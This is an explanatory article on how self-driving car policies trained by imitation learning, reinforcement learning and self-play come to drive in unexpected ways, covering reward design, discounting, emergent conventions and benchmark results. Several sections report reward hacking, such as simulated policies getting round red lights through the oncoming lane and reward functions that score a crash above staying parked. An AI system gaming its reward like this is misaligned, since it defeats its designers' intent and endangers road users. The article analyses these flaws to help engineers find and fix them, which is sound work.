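# When self-driving cars learn to drive in ways people did not expect, and how that driving should be explained

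## What counts as unexpected driving?

In a self-driving car, software steers, accelerates and brakes. Engineers once wrote most of that driving behaviour by hand, as rules. Many now let the software learn, either from recordings of human drivers or by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions in a simulator, is scored on the results, and gradually shifts toward actions that score well. Driving learned by trial and error can look strange to people in and around the car. Some of it is a mistake and some may be better than what people do, but it is hard for a passenger to tell which.

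Suppose a driverless car is in the left of two lanes on a city street and has to turn right at the next junction. Most human drivers would have moved over a block earlier. The car stays in the left lane, then signals, moves into an empty stretch of the right-hand lane, and finishes the lane change only two seconds before the turn begins. Local law allows this and nobody else has to brake, but the passenger still grabs the door handle.

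The alarm is reasonable, because a person who changes lanes that late has usually forgotten the turn and may also have missed a cyclist. But the car had the route in memory all along, so the lateness must have some other cause. Finding that cause won't settle whether the manoeuvre was acceptable, since a quirk of training can produce harmless driving and a sensible goal can produce dangerous driving. Acceptability depends on the gap, how much warning other drivers had, and what would have happened if the gap had closed.

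### Where a car's behaviour comes from

The most direct way to make a car drive is for engineers to write rules that determine its manoeuvres. Software that works this way is called a rule-based planner, and the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM) is about the simplest useful example. Treiber, Hennecke and Helbing (2000) used it in *Congested Traffic States in Empirical Observations and Microscopic Simulations* to reproduce traffic jams on German freeways. It covers a single lane and only sets a car's acceleration, based on the car's speed v, the gap s to the car in front, and the rate Δv at which it is closing on that car.

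acceleration = a × [1 − (v / v₀)⁴ − (d / s)²]

d = s₀ + vT + vΔv / (2√(ab))

Here v₀ is the speed the driver would choose on an empty road, a the maximum acceleration, b a comfortable rate of braking, s₀ the gap the driver keeps in stopped traffic, and T the time the driver prefers to stay behind the car in front. Together they give d, the desired gap. On an empty road the last term in the brackets vanishes, and the car accelerates less and less as it approaches v₀. As the actual gap shrinks toward the desired one, that term grows until it outweighs the rest and the car brakes.

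Let v₀ be 15 metres per second, s₀ 2 metres, T 1.5 seconds, a 0.73 and b 1.67 metres per second squared. When both cars are travelling at 10 metres per second, the follower's desired gap is 17 metres and its actual gap settles at about 19. If the car ahead is standing still, the desired gap rises to about 62 metres, and the follower starts braking about 70 metres away. The terms of the formula fully explain why the car braked. The IDM does not cover lane changes, so a planner built around it needs a further rule, perhaps "enter the turning lane 150 metres before the junction". If a car under such a rule moves over at 20 metres, either someone set the distance to 20 or another rule took priority, and an engineer can look up which.

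Imitation learning replaces the rules with examples. Engineers record people driving and adjust a neural network until, shown the same scenes, it outputs roughly what those people did. The result is a policy, a function that turns what the car observes into steering and acceleration. A policy trained on drivers who change lanes a block early will normally do the same, even though nobody wrote a rule for it. Such policies are less reliable in scenes that the recordings seldom contain. *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* (2026) gives the example of an imitation-trained policy that keeps straight on behind a braking car and rear-ends it, because the moments before such a stop are rare in the data. So when a policy of this kind changes lanes late, the likely cause is either late lane changes in the recordings or a scene unlike any of those recorded.

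Reinforcement learning trains a policy without examples to copy. Engineers write a reward function, which gives a numerical score to what happens at each moment, and an algorithm adjusts the policy to make the total as large as possible. *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (Abouelazm, Michel and Zöllner, 2024) sorts the usual components of these functions into safety, progress, comfort and compliance with traffic rules. For example, in *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026) of the University of Tartu trained policies on a map of their own city. Their cars earn 0.25 points for each waypoint they reach along the route. They lose points for hitting a vehicle or the edge of the road, for crossing the line at a red light, and for every tenth of a second of harsh acceleration or cornering. They also earn small bonuses for staying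 near the lane centre and pointing the right way.

The terms in a reward function can conflict, and training optimizes only their total. Abouelazm and colleagues describe a car facing an obstacle that blocks its path. If every moment of waiting carries a small penalty, a long enough wait is penalized more than a crash, so a policy that crashes scores better than one that keeps waiting.

Most such totals are also discounted, meaning that the algorithm multiplies each reward by a factor slightly below one for every step of delay, so later rewards count for less. With a factor of 0.99 and ten steps a second, a reward ten seconds off counts for 37 per cent of its full value, and one a minute off for about a quarter of one per cent. Discounting is one possible cause of odd driving, but the simplest explanation for the late lane change is that the car received no reward for moving over early. Neither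 an engineer nor a human driver's demonstration set the timing at two seconds.

A simulated car also needs traffic to practise in. In self-play, the other road users are controlled by copies of the policy under training or, *TerraZero* (2026) adds, by earlier versions of it. As the policy improves, the traffic improves too, so practice gets harder without anyone having to redesign it. But because none of the other drivers is a person, the copies can settle on a convention (a shared way of coordinating, such as who goes first through a narrow gap) that works among themselves but that no human driver shares. *SPACeR* (2025) names this divergence from human behaviour as one of the main obstacles to using self-play on real roads.

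Real systems mix these methods. *DriveZero* (2026) includes a self-play variant in which one policy drives the car under training and up to ten of its neighbours, while the rest of the traffic follows recorded human movements or the IDM. Saying that the car learned a habit therefore rarely explains fully where the habit came from.

### Unexpected by whom?

People get their expectations of a car from at least three sources. The traffic code defines what drivers must do. Local convention is what drivers actually do and expect of one another. The engineers' specification is what they set out to build, whether expressed as rules, requirements or terms in a reward function. A passenger mostly relies on convention, a police officer on the code, and an engineer on the specification, so the same manoeuvre can surprise one of them but not the others.

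The three can differ even in an ordinary situation, such as when two cars reach a four-way stop at the same moment. The rule gives priority to the car on the right. In practice, the more assertive driver usually goes first, as the reporter Katherine Bindley said in Connecticut Public's interview *Do Waymo self-driving vehicles need way more driving ettiquete?* (2025). The early cars of Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, instead always let the other driver go. A car that waits when it has priority breaks no law, but it leaves the other driver unsure who will go first.

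Stop signs show how much common driving practice can differ from the law. American law generally requires a complete stop, but drivers in two studies made one less than half the time. The Federal Highway Administration's *Evaluating the Relationship Between the Driver and the Roadway* (2024) used cameras and sensors in volunteers' cars. In 111 ordinary approaches to rural stop signs, 25 per cent were full stops and 44 per cent were rolling stops, in which the driver clearly braked but never halted. In the remaining third, the car went through at more than about five miles an hour. *Glucose Control, Sleep, Obesity, and Real-World Driver Safety at Stop Intersections* (2022), a medical study, excluded approaches where other traffic or pedestrians affected the driver's speed. Of 3,004 approaches, 1,140 (38 per cent) ended in a full stop, and most of the others were rolling stops. Neither sample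 represents all drivers, since one was rural and the other was recruited for research on diabetes.

The habit depends partly on other traffic. At the all-way stops in the Federal Highway Administration's data, drivers were 7.6 times as likely to make at least a rolling stop when another vehicle stood opposite. In effect, many people treat the stop sign as a yield sign.

Software that obeys the traffic code at such a junction can therefore annoy its users. Tesla's driver-assistance system used to roll through stop signs until the US road-safety regulator stepped in. In *Why do drivers and automation disengage the automation?* (2023), one owner calls the rolling stop "a natural normal thing to do" and finds the car less natural without it; another reports using the system less. The specification had changed from following convention to following the code. Perry and Ammari interviewed 16 owners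 of partly automated cars for *Navigating Algorithmic Opacity* (2026) and heard a similar wish for driving "like a human", by which people meant like the humans nearby. They add that a full stop can itself be dangerous when the driver behind does not expect it.

Engineers also depart from the traffic code on purpose. The Tartu map stores stop signs and give-way signs as the same kind of line. Give-way signs are much more common in the city, so Sisask and colleagues chose not to penalise crossing these lines. If a policy trained this way drives past a stop sign on an empty road without stopping, it is doing what its makers intended even though it is breaking the law.

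Traffic rules can even conflict with each other. *Waymo's Self-Driving Cars Are Suddenly Behaving Like New York Cabbies* (Bindley, 2025) quotes Chris Ludwick, a Waymo product director, about a delivery truck stopped in the lane. A driver behind it may not cross a double yellow line to pass, but also should not obstruct traffic. Ludwick says a person would go round the truck, and that Waymo's cars now do so too.

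### Sorting the departures

Knowing only that a manoeuvre was unexpected does little to help people decide what to do about it. It helps to ask separately whether the manoeuvre was usual, whether it was legal, and whether it was safe.

| Departure | Example | What it calls for |
|---|---|---|
| Legal but unusual | Changing lanes two seconds before a turn, into a clear gap | An explanation for the passenger, and a check that other drivers can cope with it |
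| Illegal but safer | Crossing a solid line to leave a fallen cyclist more room | A justification that an outsider can test, with limits on when the exception applies |
| Illegal and no safer | Getting round a red light by way of the oncoming lane, as a policy of Sisask and colleagues did in simulation | A repair to the reward function, the map or the training |
| Unsafe whatever the rule | Driving at the posted limit on ice, because the reward function takes the limit as its target speed | Stopping the behaviour at once and looking for the cause afterwards |

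The late lane change may need no repair. If it is as safe as it looks, the problem is what the passenger could not see, and information might solve it. But a manoeuvre that is safe only while nobody else reacts badly to it is less safe than it seems. Crossing a solid line for the cyclist is harder to handle. The car was right this time, but a general permission to break rules whenever the software calculates a benefit goes much further, and it raises legal questions that one good outcome cannot settle. Nothing justifies what the car did at the red light, so the engineers need to find the cause and remove it. A fluent account of the manoeuvre would not help the passenger. The icy road changes the order of work, because each trip made during the investigation adds risk. The target speed in that example is set in a common way. Abouelazm and colleagues found that reward functions often base it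 on the speed limit, with no allowance for weather or traffic.

Some behaviour is hard to assign to a single row. Passing the delivery truck belongs in the second row if the car would otherwise stand in moving traffic and the opposite lane is clear for a long way, but in the last row if a bend hides that lane. The rolling stop is illegal but common, and its safety is uncertain. Federal Highway Administration researchers compared ordinary approaches with 19 crashes and near-crashes on roads with a stop sign. Drivers had failed to stop in 42 per cent of the dangerous cases and 32 per cent of the ordinary ones, while rolling stops were slightly rarer in the dangerous cases, at 37 per cent against 44. With only 19 events, these differences could be chance, so they are not enough to place the rolling stop in any row.

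### One odd manoeuvre, or a style?

This section has so far considered single manoeuvres. A driving style is a stable pattern in how a driver balances speed, distance, comfort and courtesy across many situations. One late lane change reveals almost nothing about a car's style, but a car that changes lanes late at every junction, follows closely and pulls away briskly does have a style.

In a rule-based planner, the driving style is set by parameters that anyone can read. Cutting T in the IDM from 1.5 seconds to 0.8 reduces the desired gap behind a car at 10 metres per second from 17 metres to 10, on every road. In a policy trained by reinforcement learning, the style comes largely from the weights in the reward. Sisask and colleagues vary those weights at random from car to car and feed most of them to the network as an input, so that one policy can drive in many styles. This is called reward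 conditioning. At 10 metres per second, a car with the highest collision weight loses 2 points for hitting another vehicle, as much as it earns from eight waypoints. A car with a tenth of that weight loses 0.2 points, less than it earns from one waypoint, and can keep driving in the simulator afterwards. The same network drives the first car cautiously and the second with little regard for collisions.

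Commercial systems also have driving styles, though their owners seldom learn what produces them. The Tesla drivers Perry and Ammari interviewed could choose among profiles such as Chill and Assertive, but had to work out by trial and error what each one did. Waymo changed its whole fleet's style when it set out to make its cars, in Ludwick's words, "confidently assertive". A pedestrian in Bindley's article guessed that Waymo had made such a change after one of its cars began to accelerate as soon as he had cleared its front bumper. He was right, but a single acceleration could not have shown it, because a car with the old settings might have done the same if its sensors had placed him a metre further on.

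A single manoeuvre and a driving style also need different explanations. A passenger who asks about one manoeuvre wants to know where the gap was and what the other cars were doing. Those details explain very little about a style, because a style holds across hundreds of scenes. Its explanation has to come from the parameters, the recordings or the reward that produced it.

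## Why does reinforcement learning produce driving that nobody specified?

Engineers who train a car by reinforcement learning decide how to score its driving and leave the training algorithm to find driving that scores well. The reward function may have only a handful of terms, while a trip involves thousands of small choices about speed, position and timing. Many of those choices result from things the engineers never thought about, such as a gap in the reward function, how the algorithm weights future rewards, the traffic the car practised in, or the simulated vehicle.

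### What the reward leaves out

The problem is clearest when the reward function is very short. In *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026) gave simulated cars 1 point for coming within two metres of their destination, took away 1 point for a collision or leaving the road, and scored everything else at zero. As they point out, a car trained only to arrive safely might reverse the whole way, travel sideways or drive against traffic. Each would earn the same point as ordinary driving.

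Their simulator prevents a car from driving straight sideways by limiting how far it can slide for each metre it rolls, but it allows reversing. A car can move up to 3.5 metres forwards or backwards in each tenth of a second, which is 126 kilometres an hour. Cars usually drive forwards only because the destination is usually ahead. When it is behind them, reversing all the way earns as much reward as turning round first, and it is quicker.

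When a reward is underspecified, many policies earn the same total, and the reward function does not single out the one people had in mind. Designers can add terms to remedy this, but each term changes behaviour in its own way. *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play* (Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues, 2025) uses nine reward terms in its self-play simulator, Gigaflow, including a penalty for reversing. When their destination is behind them, some Gigaflow cars make a multi-point turn, while others avoid the reversing penalty by driving round the block.

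In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) warn especially about reward shaping, which means adding terms that reward a way of driving instead of a result. For example, a penalty for changing lanes discourages a car from moving away from a vehicle behaving erratically. One motorway reward they describe gives 0.5 points for overtaking and subtracts 0.25 for each lane change. A car that pulls out, passes and moves back in therefore scores zero on these two terms, while a car that passes and stays out scores 0.25. The designers probably wanted fast driving without needless lane changes, but their reward favours cars that don't move back in after overtaking.

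Leaving a term out of the reward function also has consequences. Knox and colleagues give the example of a passenger whose driver brakes later than the passenger would like. Even if the stop is safe, the passenger is briefly unsure whether the driver has noticed the hazard, and a reward function that measures only progress and collisions ignores that distress. The passenger who grabbed the door handle during the late lane change was in the same position.

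### Why haste pays

Discounting favors faster driving even when the reward function doesn't include time. Suppose that arriving earns 1 point, crashing loses 1 point, and the algorithm multiplies each reward by 0.99 for every step of delay. At the start of the trip, a plan that arrives after 38 steps is worth 0.99³⁸, or 0.683, while one that takes 64 steps is worth 0.99⁶⁴, or 0.526.

Now let the slow plan be free of risk, and let the fast one have a probability p of crashing at the moment it would have arrived. The fast plan is then worth

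(1 − p) × 0.683 − p × 0.683 = 0.683 × (1 − 2p)

This stays above 0.526 as long as p is below about 11.5 per cent. If the crash came halfway through the fast trip, the algorithm would discount the penalty less, and the limit would fall to about 10.4 per cent.

The calculation shows which behaviour the incentive favours, but it does not predict a crash rate. A plan that is both fast and safe beats either of these two, and training will favour such a plan wherever one exists. The numbers are realistic. Cornelisse and colleagues used a discount of 0.99 with steps of a tenth of a second, and two kinds of policy they trained took 38 and 64 steps on average to finish. They attribute the policies' hurry to discounting, and note that human drivers want to arrive on time but rarely as early as possible.

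The strength of the incentive depends heavily on the discount and the length of a step. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues used a discount of 0.999 with steps of 0.3 seconds. With those settings, the acceptable crash risk for the same two trips, lasting 3.8 and 6.4 seconds, falls from 11.5 per cent to about 0.4 per cent. By contrast, one older system that Knox and colleagues reviewed used a discount of 0.9 with steps of 0.1 seconds. A crash five seconds ahead then counts for about half a per cent of its full penalty, so training gives the policy almost no incentive to prepare for it.

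Engineers could avoid all this by not discounting. Knox and colleagues regard the undiscounted total reward as the proper measure for a trip that has an end. But nine of the ten systems they examined most closely appear to use discounting, since it helps deep neural networks learn.

Even with mild discounting, a policy could gain by driving through a red light instead of waiting a long time, so Gigaflow limits red lights to ten seconds. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues also turn off their small time penalty while a car is stationary. This removes part of the incentive to crash that Abouelazm and colleagues described, where a long enough wait behind an obstacle scores worse than a crash.

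Discounting also applies to penalties, so it favors delaying them. Some published reward functions penalize every lane change, and the later the penalty comes, the less it lowers the total discounted reward. A policy that has to change lanes before a turn therefore gains by changing as late as it safely can. This is a second possible cause of the late lane change, besides the lack of any reward for moving over early.

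A test that Knox and colleagues propose for finding loopholes could distinguish the two causes. An engineer computes the total reward for the actual drive, then for the same drive except that the car changes lanes a block earlier. If the late version scores higher, the reward encourages changing lanes late. If the totals are equal, the reward favors neither timing, and the late change has some other source. Neither result shows whether the late lane change was safe.

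### Which side to pass on

Some unexpected driving would be good driving somewhere else. Imagine two cars meeting on a road without markings. Each driver can keep left or right. If both make the same choice, they pass each other and earn 1 point each; otherwise they block each other and lose 1 point each.

| | Other driver keeps left | Other driver keeps right |
|---|---|---|
| **Car keeps left** | +1 each | −1 each |
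| **Car keeps right** | −1 each | +1 each |

In self-play, one policy controls both cars. Suppose that early in training it chooses right 51 per cent of the time. Keeping right then gains 1 point in 51 per cent of meetings and loses 1 point in the other 49 per cent, for an average gain of 0.02 points. Keeping left loses 0.02 points on average. Training therefore makes keeping right a little more common, which raises its average score further, until every car keeps right. If the policy had slightly favoured left early on, every car would have ended up keeping left. Both outcomes earn the full 1 point per meeting, so engineers cannot tell from the training score which side people use.

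The difference appears only on the road. A policy that keeps left among people who keep right 99 per cent of the time scores, on average, 0.01 × 1 + 0.99 × (−1) = −0.98 points per meeting.

*Learning Existing Social Conventions via Observationally Augmented Self-Play* (Lerer and Peysakhovich, 2018) describes an example from a simple traffic game. Ten agents moved around a grid, earning 1 point for each goal and losing 5 for hitting one another. Over 20 separate training runs, some groups settled on driving on the left and others on the right, though the rewards specified neither. When an agent was moved into a group that drove on the other side, it earned much less than it had with its training partners.

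Engineers can settle the side of the road in advance, because maps record the direction of each lane and a reward function can penalise driving against it. Other conventions are harder to write down. No map records who goes first when two cars reach a narrow gap together, or how long one driver must hesitate before the other takes it as an invitation to go. There can also be many possible conventions. In another experiment by Lerer and Peysakhovich, one agent had to direct another to one of three landmarks using any of 20 symbols. There are 20 × 19 × 18 = 6,840 ways to give each landmark its own symbol, all of which work equally well, and agents trained in separate pairs could not understand each other.

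Self-play can also settle on the worse of two conventions. In a third game, two agents could each collect plants for 1 point, or step on a stag together for 5 points each. Going for the stag alone earned nothing. Early in training, partners are unreliable, so collecting plants earns more points, and none of the pairs trained by ordinary self-play learned to hunt together.

A more detailed reward does not necessarily help a car cope with drivers it has not trained with. *Beyond Self-Play and Scale* (2026) trained policies under two reward functions, for up to 100 billion steps each. The simple one covered reaching the goal, collisions and leaving the road, while the complex one added terms such as comfort and lane alignment. At-fault collisions were contacts that the scoring rules attribute to the car under test. The policies had more of these collisions among vehicles driven by the IDM than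 among copies of themselves, and the gap was wider under the complex reward. IDM traffic is a crude stand-in for people, but it does show how a policy copes with unfamiliar drivers.

### A different body and different senses

A learned driver may also act differently from a person because it has different information. In the simulator that Cornelisse and colleagues used, the policy receives the position, size, heading and speed of up to 31 road users within 50 metres, in every direction at once. A person has to turn their head or check a mirror to see behind them. But the policy's inputs don't include brake lights, indicators or faces. It could move smoothly into a gap beside its rear wheel that a person would have to look for, but fail to react when another driver waves it through.

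The traffic in training also affects which driving is sensible. In Gigaflow, up to 5 per cent of cars occasionally cannot detect other vehicles, and up to 10 per cent brake sharply at random moments. The policy cannot distinguish these cars from the others, so keeping a large gap behind an ordinary-looking car makes sense in that traffic, though a passenger on a quiet street might find it timid.

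A policy also learns to drive with the physical abilities of its simulated vehicle. Cornelisse and colleagues simulate vehicles that can accelerate at up to 8 metres per second squared, enough to go from standstill to 100 kilometres an hour in about 3.5 seconds. Few family cars can do that, so a policy that learned to pull into gaps with such a vehicle could misjudge them in a slower one. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues address this by varying the vehicle's length from 0.8 to 7 metres, along with its acceleration limits and its response to throttle and steering, and giving these values to the policy as inputs. The same network can then drive a short, nimble vehicle differently from a long, sluggish one.

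The driving also depends on which controls the policy can use. A Gigaflow policy picks one of twelve combinations of forward and sideways jerk, the rate at which acceleration changes, and *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* uses the same set. With this set, a policy can start braking only at a jerk of 4 or 15 metres per second cubed. In one of Gigaflow's 0.3-second training steps, a coasting car of average responsiveness reaches a deceleration of 1.2 metres per second squared with the gentler option and 4.5 with the harsher one. A person pressing a pedal can choose anything in between. An abrupt stop may therefore reflect the available controls more than the danger of the situation.

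### One network, many styles

Reward conditioning produces variety deliberately. The reward at each step is a weighted sum of terms:

r = w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + … + wₙrₙ

The terms of the reward might measure things such as collisions, comfort and lane position. As in the work of Sisask and colleagues, the weights on these terms vary from car to car, and the network receives them as an input. Each car gets new weights at the start of every episode, drawn from ranges the engineers have chosen, and the algorithm uses them to compute that car's reward. The network learns which action brings the most reward for a given scene and set of weights. All the cars share one network, so it learns from both careful and reckless driving.

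During training, cars cannot see one another's reward weights, so each must cope with neighbours whose driving style it does not know. After training, engineers choose one set of weights and keep it fixed while the car drives, as *CounterPlay* (2026) describes. *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* calls its choice the "careful-driver" setting. In Gigaflow, the basic collision penalty ranges from 0 to 3 points and the penalty for running a red light from 0 to 1. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues set both to the maximum for their long safety test.

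Picking a style this way can also change behaviour that the settings don't directly describe. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues drew 200 random sets of weights and other reward settings and had the policy drive the same scenes with each. They grouped the resulting paths and found that the best predictor of a path's group was the car's preferred offset from the centre of its lane. A car set to sit right of centre tended to pick the left lane, because that kept it further from the edge of the road. A car with a high weight on staying centred avoided lane changes, even when one would have got it to its goal sooner.

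Reward conditioning therefore still leaves engineers with a design problem. *Beyond Self-Play and Scale* notes that they now have to search for good ranges of weights instead of good weights. Gigaflow's policy takes twelve such settings. Even if each could only be high or low, there would be 4,096 combinations, far too many for anyone to watch each one in traffic.

### How much crashing a reward accepts

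Some flaws in a reward function can be found before anyone trains a policy with it. Knox and colleagues propose eight checks. The first four cover outright faults: unsafe reward shaping, a ranking of trips that people would reject, too high a tolerance for risk, and loopholes that a policy can learn. The other four cover warning signs: a missing outcome, an outcome counted twice, weights tuned by trial and error, and an incomplete published description.

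They applied these checks to 19 publications on reinforcement learning for driving and studied ten of them in detail. Thirteen of the 19 clearly used reward shaping. All eight teams that explained their reward design had adjusted the rewards until the policy drove acceptably. This tends to catch blatant loopholes, such as a car circling to collect the same progress reward repeatedly. But the resulting rewards may suit only the situations the designers tested, and glaring loopholes still occur, as with the Tartu policies that got round red lights. When a policy earns reward in a way that defeats the reward's purpose, this is usually called reward hacking. Knox and colleagues dislike the term because it blames the learner for correctly optimizing a flawed function.

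Their simplest comparison is between a car that stays parked and one that drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination. Almost anyone would prefer the parked car. Of the nine reward functions for which they could estimate the total reward in both cases, seven gave the crash the higher total. One of the seven came with CARLA, a widely used driving simulator. It gave 1 point for each metre of progress and deducted 0.00002 points if the car was completely destroyed. On a one-kilometre trip, staying parked scored 0, crashing halfway scored 501, and arriving scored 1,003.

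For the two that passed, Knox and colleagues worked out how much crash risk the reward accepts. They looked for the probability of success p at which driving and staying parked have equal value:

value of parking = p × value of arriving + (1 − p) × value of crashing

One reward, for crossing junctions, gave −1 for staying put until time ran out, 0.8 for arriving and −10.1 for crashing. Driving scores higher on average than staying put if the chance of arriving is above about 0.835, so the reward favours driving even when almost one attempt in six ends in a crash. Since each crossing is only about 20 metres long, that is a collision every 110 metres. The more cautious of the two rewards favours driving even with one collision per kilometre. By the paper's rough estimate, even a drunk American driver aged 16 or 17 crashes 2,000 times less often than once per kilometre.

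These figures cover nine reward functions from research published between 2017 and 2020, one of them for a racing game. Later reward functions at least tend to give a parked car a higher score than a crashed one. Cornelisse and colleagues used a reward of −1 for crashing, 0 for staying put and 1 for arriving. By the same calculation, though, driving scores no worse than staying put even with one crash for every successful trip. In Gigaflow's cautious setting, the collision penalty also grows with speed, so a crash at 10 metres per second loses 4 points, while reaching a destination earns 1. Ignoring the smaller terms, driving still scores no worse than staying put with a crash on one trip in five.

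Yet the Gigaflow policy with that setting drove 3 million kilometres between incidents in simulation. The crash risk that a reward makes worth taking is therefore a poor predictor of how often the trained car will crash. The calculation compares taking that risk only with staying parked, but a capable policy can usually arrive safely, and even a small penalty makes that better than crashing. A weak collision penalty is harmful in the remaining cases, where the safe choice means a long delay or giving up the trip.

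Setting a high collision penalty from the start can backfire, because an untrained car that crashes constantly may learn never to move. Lerer and Peysakhovich had this problem in their traffic game and solved it by increasing the penalty gradually over the first half of training. Knox and colleagues recommend a similar approach. They also suggest expressing every outcome in money, so that the weight of a crash has some basis outside the training process. The US Department of Transportation already has a figure for deaths, having valued a statistical life at 11.6 million dollars in 2020.

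### Why imitation learning invents less

Imitation learning closes many of these gaps even when nobody has noticed them. Training penalises a policy for departing from the recorded actions, so reversing all the way to a destination scores badly even if no engineer thought to forbid it. The recordings also show which side of the road people drive on locally and who usually goes first at junctions. The policy learns its speed by copying people, not by maximising a discounted arrival bonus.

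A policy trained to imitate recorded driving behaves unexpectedly mostly because its errors build up. A small mistake puts the car in a position slightly different from any in the recordings, where another mistake is more likely. Suppose the policy has a 1 per cent chance at each step of making an error it cannot recover from. After 90 steps, or nine seconds, it has only a 40 per cent chance of still being on course.

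Results from Cornelisse and colleagues fit this pattern. They trained a small imitation policy on 30 minutes of human driving. On recorded scenes left out of its training, it chose movements close to the human driver's 87 per cent of the time. When it drove through such scenes itself, it reached its destination without colliding or leaving the road in only 37 per cent of them. With 30 hours of recordings, the figures rose to 95 and 67 per cent.

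More data helps. The same researchers tested SMART, a stronger imitation-trained model, among road users who repeated their recorded movements. SMART left the road in 16.8 per cent of scenes after training on 30 minutes of driving, and in 1.1 per cent after training on 52 days. A policy trained by self-play alone, with no recorded human driving to copy, left the road in 0.6 per cent.

Even with unlimited recordings, a policy that copies people also copies their traffic violations. A car that learned from the drivers in the two American stop-sign studies would roll through most stop signs. Many passengers would find this normal, but a police officer could issue a ticket for it.

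## What new driving has emerged in simulators and racing games?

Simulated cars with no human driving to copy have still learned habits that people already have, such as keeping to lanes and taking turns at a merge. A racing program has also found ways through corners that champions had never considered. How surprising these results are depends on how much of the behavior engineers had already put into the reward function, which varies a lot between projects.

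### Road rules that nobody wrote

In *Emergent Road Rules in Multi-Agent Driving Environments*, Pal, Philion and colleagues (2020) studied which traffic rules would appear among simulated cars trained only to travel quickly without crashing. A car earned 1 point for reaching its destination, lost 1 for hitting something or leaving the road, and lost less for abrupt control or slow progress. When two cars collided, each lost 1 point, whichever caused the crash. All the cars shared one policy and practised on small maps, including a four-way junction, a stretch of highway and junctions copied from real cities.

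The cars sensed their surroundings through a simulated lidar, which measured the distance to the nearest object along each of many rays, up to 50 metres away. The researchers could make the lidar less reliable by blanking a random share of the rays at each moment. The policy received the state of a traffic light as a number (0, 0.5 or 1), with no indication of which number meant stop. After training, the researchers watched how the cars responded to each number and assigned it a colour to match.

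A car alone at the junction had no reason to obey the traffic light, because there were no other cars to hit. Cars obeyed more often when there were more of them and when their lidar was worse. A car with good lidar can see a gap in crossing traffic and drive through on red, so it gains less from a signal that the other cars also follow.

Lanes appeared under similar conditions. When the policy could choose each car's path as well as its speed, and there were only a few cars, they circled the junction as if it were a roundabout. Eight cars kept to the right-hand side of the road, in two lanes. Blanking a quarter or half of the lidar rays made cars keep to their lanes more consistently, but with three quarters blanked, the policy no longer learned well. The researchers describe cars with full knowledge of the map and of one another as aggressive and unlike human drivers. So the human-looking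 rules depended partly on giving the cars something like human limitations.

Other habits emerged in separate experiments. At a junction, the car that arrived first also left first about 85 per cent of the time. Most cars kept more than 6 metres from pedestrians at a crosswalk. When the researchers let each car send a one-bit signal to the car behind, the signal came to match the sender's heading, much as an indicator does. The match was closer when the lidar was worse. On a one-way highway, ten cars sorted themselves by speed, with the fastest on the right, whereas the fast lane is normally on the left in places where people drive on the right.

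The researchers also measured whether cars kept a safe distance, meaning enough room to brake down to the speed of the car ahead:

required gap = (difference in speed)² / (2 × maximum braking)

For example, a car that is closing at 5 metres per second and can brake at 5 metres per second squared needs a gap of 2.5 metres. The simulated cars kept the required gap 98.45 per cent of the time, against 99.56 per cent for human drivers in recordings from real roads, so they broke the rule about three and a half times as often. The rule is also lenient. It requires no gap between two cars travelling at the same speed, so a car could tailgate at motorway speed and still comply.

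These cars had much less freedom than real ones. In several of the experiments, they followed fixed paths and controlled only their speed. Even when the policy chose a path, it chose only once, at the start, so the cars could not change lanes.

### Learning to merge

Cars in Gigaflow, Apple's self-play simulator, can change lanes, turn around and pick another route. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues trained their policy there on 1.6 billion kilometres of driving, or about 9,500 years, without any recordings of human driving. The run took less than ten days on a single machine with eight graphics processors. At their quoted rate of under 5 dollars per million kilometres, it would have cost less than 8,000 dollars. Up to 150 road users shared each simulated world, on variations of eight maps with 136 kilometres of lanes in total.

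As training went on, the cars began to do things that no engineer had scripted. They took turns in zipper merges, worked their way through crowded roundabouts, untangled occasional gridlocks and made multi-point turns to get away from blocked roads. The researchers followed one of these skills as it developed, in a test where an obstruction forced several highway lanes into one:

- After about one year of combined driving experience, the cars left their lanes and crashed.
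- After ten years they avoided one another, but only cars on the right got through.
- After about 50 years they could merge, though cars in the leftmost lane usually failed.
- After about 950 years every car got through reliably and without incident.

Copies of one policy drove all the cars in this test, so it shows that the copies could coordinate with each other. A person in the next lane might not recognize whose turn it was.

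The same policy also adapted its driving to its vehicle. When an obstacle was in the way, a narrow vehicle squeezed past it, a compact one made a U-turn and a larger one made a three-point turn. When the researchers blocked the road 156 metres ahead, the car took a different route well before reaching the obstruction. In another test, it moved briefly into the oncoming lane to escape a tailgater.

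Self-play can also produce unwelcome driving, as it did with the Tartu policies that got around red lights. The evidence that Gigaflow drives well comes mainly from tests that other researchers designed.

### How well the policies score

Three of these tests, or benchmarks, are especially common. CARLA sends a car along routes of one to three kilometres through simulated towns, with hazards such as a pedestrian darting into the road. nuPlan and Waymax use scenes of 8 to 14 seconds, reconstructed from recordings of real traffic. The Gigaflow policy had not trained on any of the three benchmarks, yet it achieved the best score at the time on each.

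*TerraZero*, published in July 2026, describes a later self-play system from the company Applied Intuition. Its cars train on maps of real places with invented traffic. Besides copies of the policy, each scene can include rule-based vehicles, construction zones, crashed cars and jaywalking pedestrians. The developers tested the system on val14, a standard set of nuPlan scenes, and on InterPlan, which rewrites nuPlan scenes into rare situations such as accident sites and overtaking with oncoming traffic.

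| Benchmark (maximum 100) | Best earlier system | Gigaflow | TerraZero |
|---|---|---|---|
| CARLA, average of three route sets | 88.3 | 94.7 | not reported |
| Waymax | at most 94.3 | 99.16 | not reported |
| nuPlan val14 | 92.2 before Gigaflow | 93.8 | 94.19 |
| InterPlan, 80 scenes | 63.66 | not reported | 70.87 |

Waymax has no official overall score, so Cusumano-Towner and colleagues calculated the Waymax figure by multiplying progress by the share of scenes in which the car neither collided with anything nor left the road. Progress is the total distance driven divided by the distance the recorded human drivers covered, capped at 1. Their policy drove about 7 per cent further than the humans in the same time, so it scored 1 for progress and lost points only for the 0.43 per cent of scenes with a collision and the 0.43 per cent in which it left the road.

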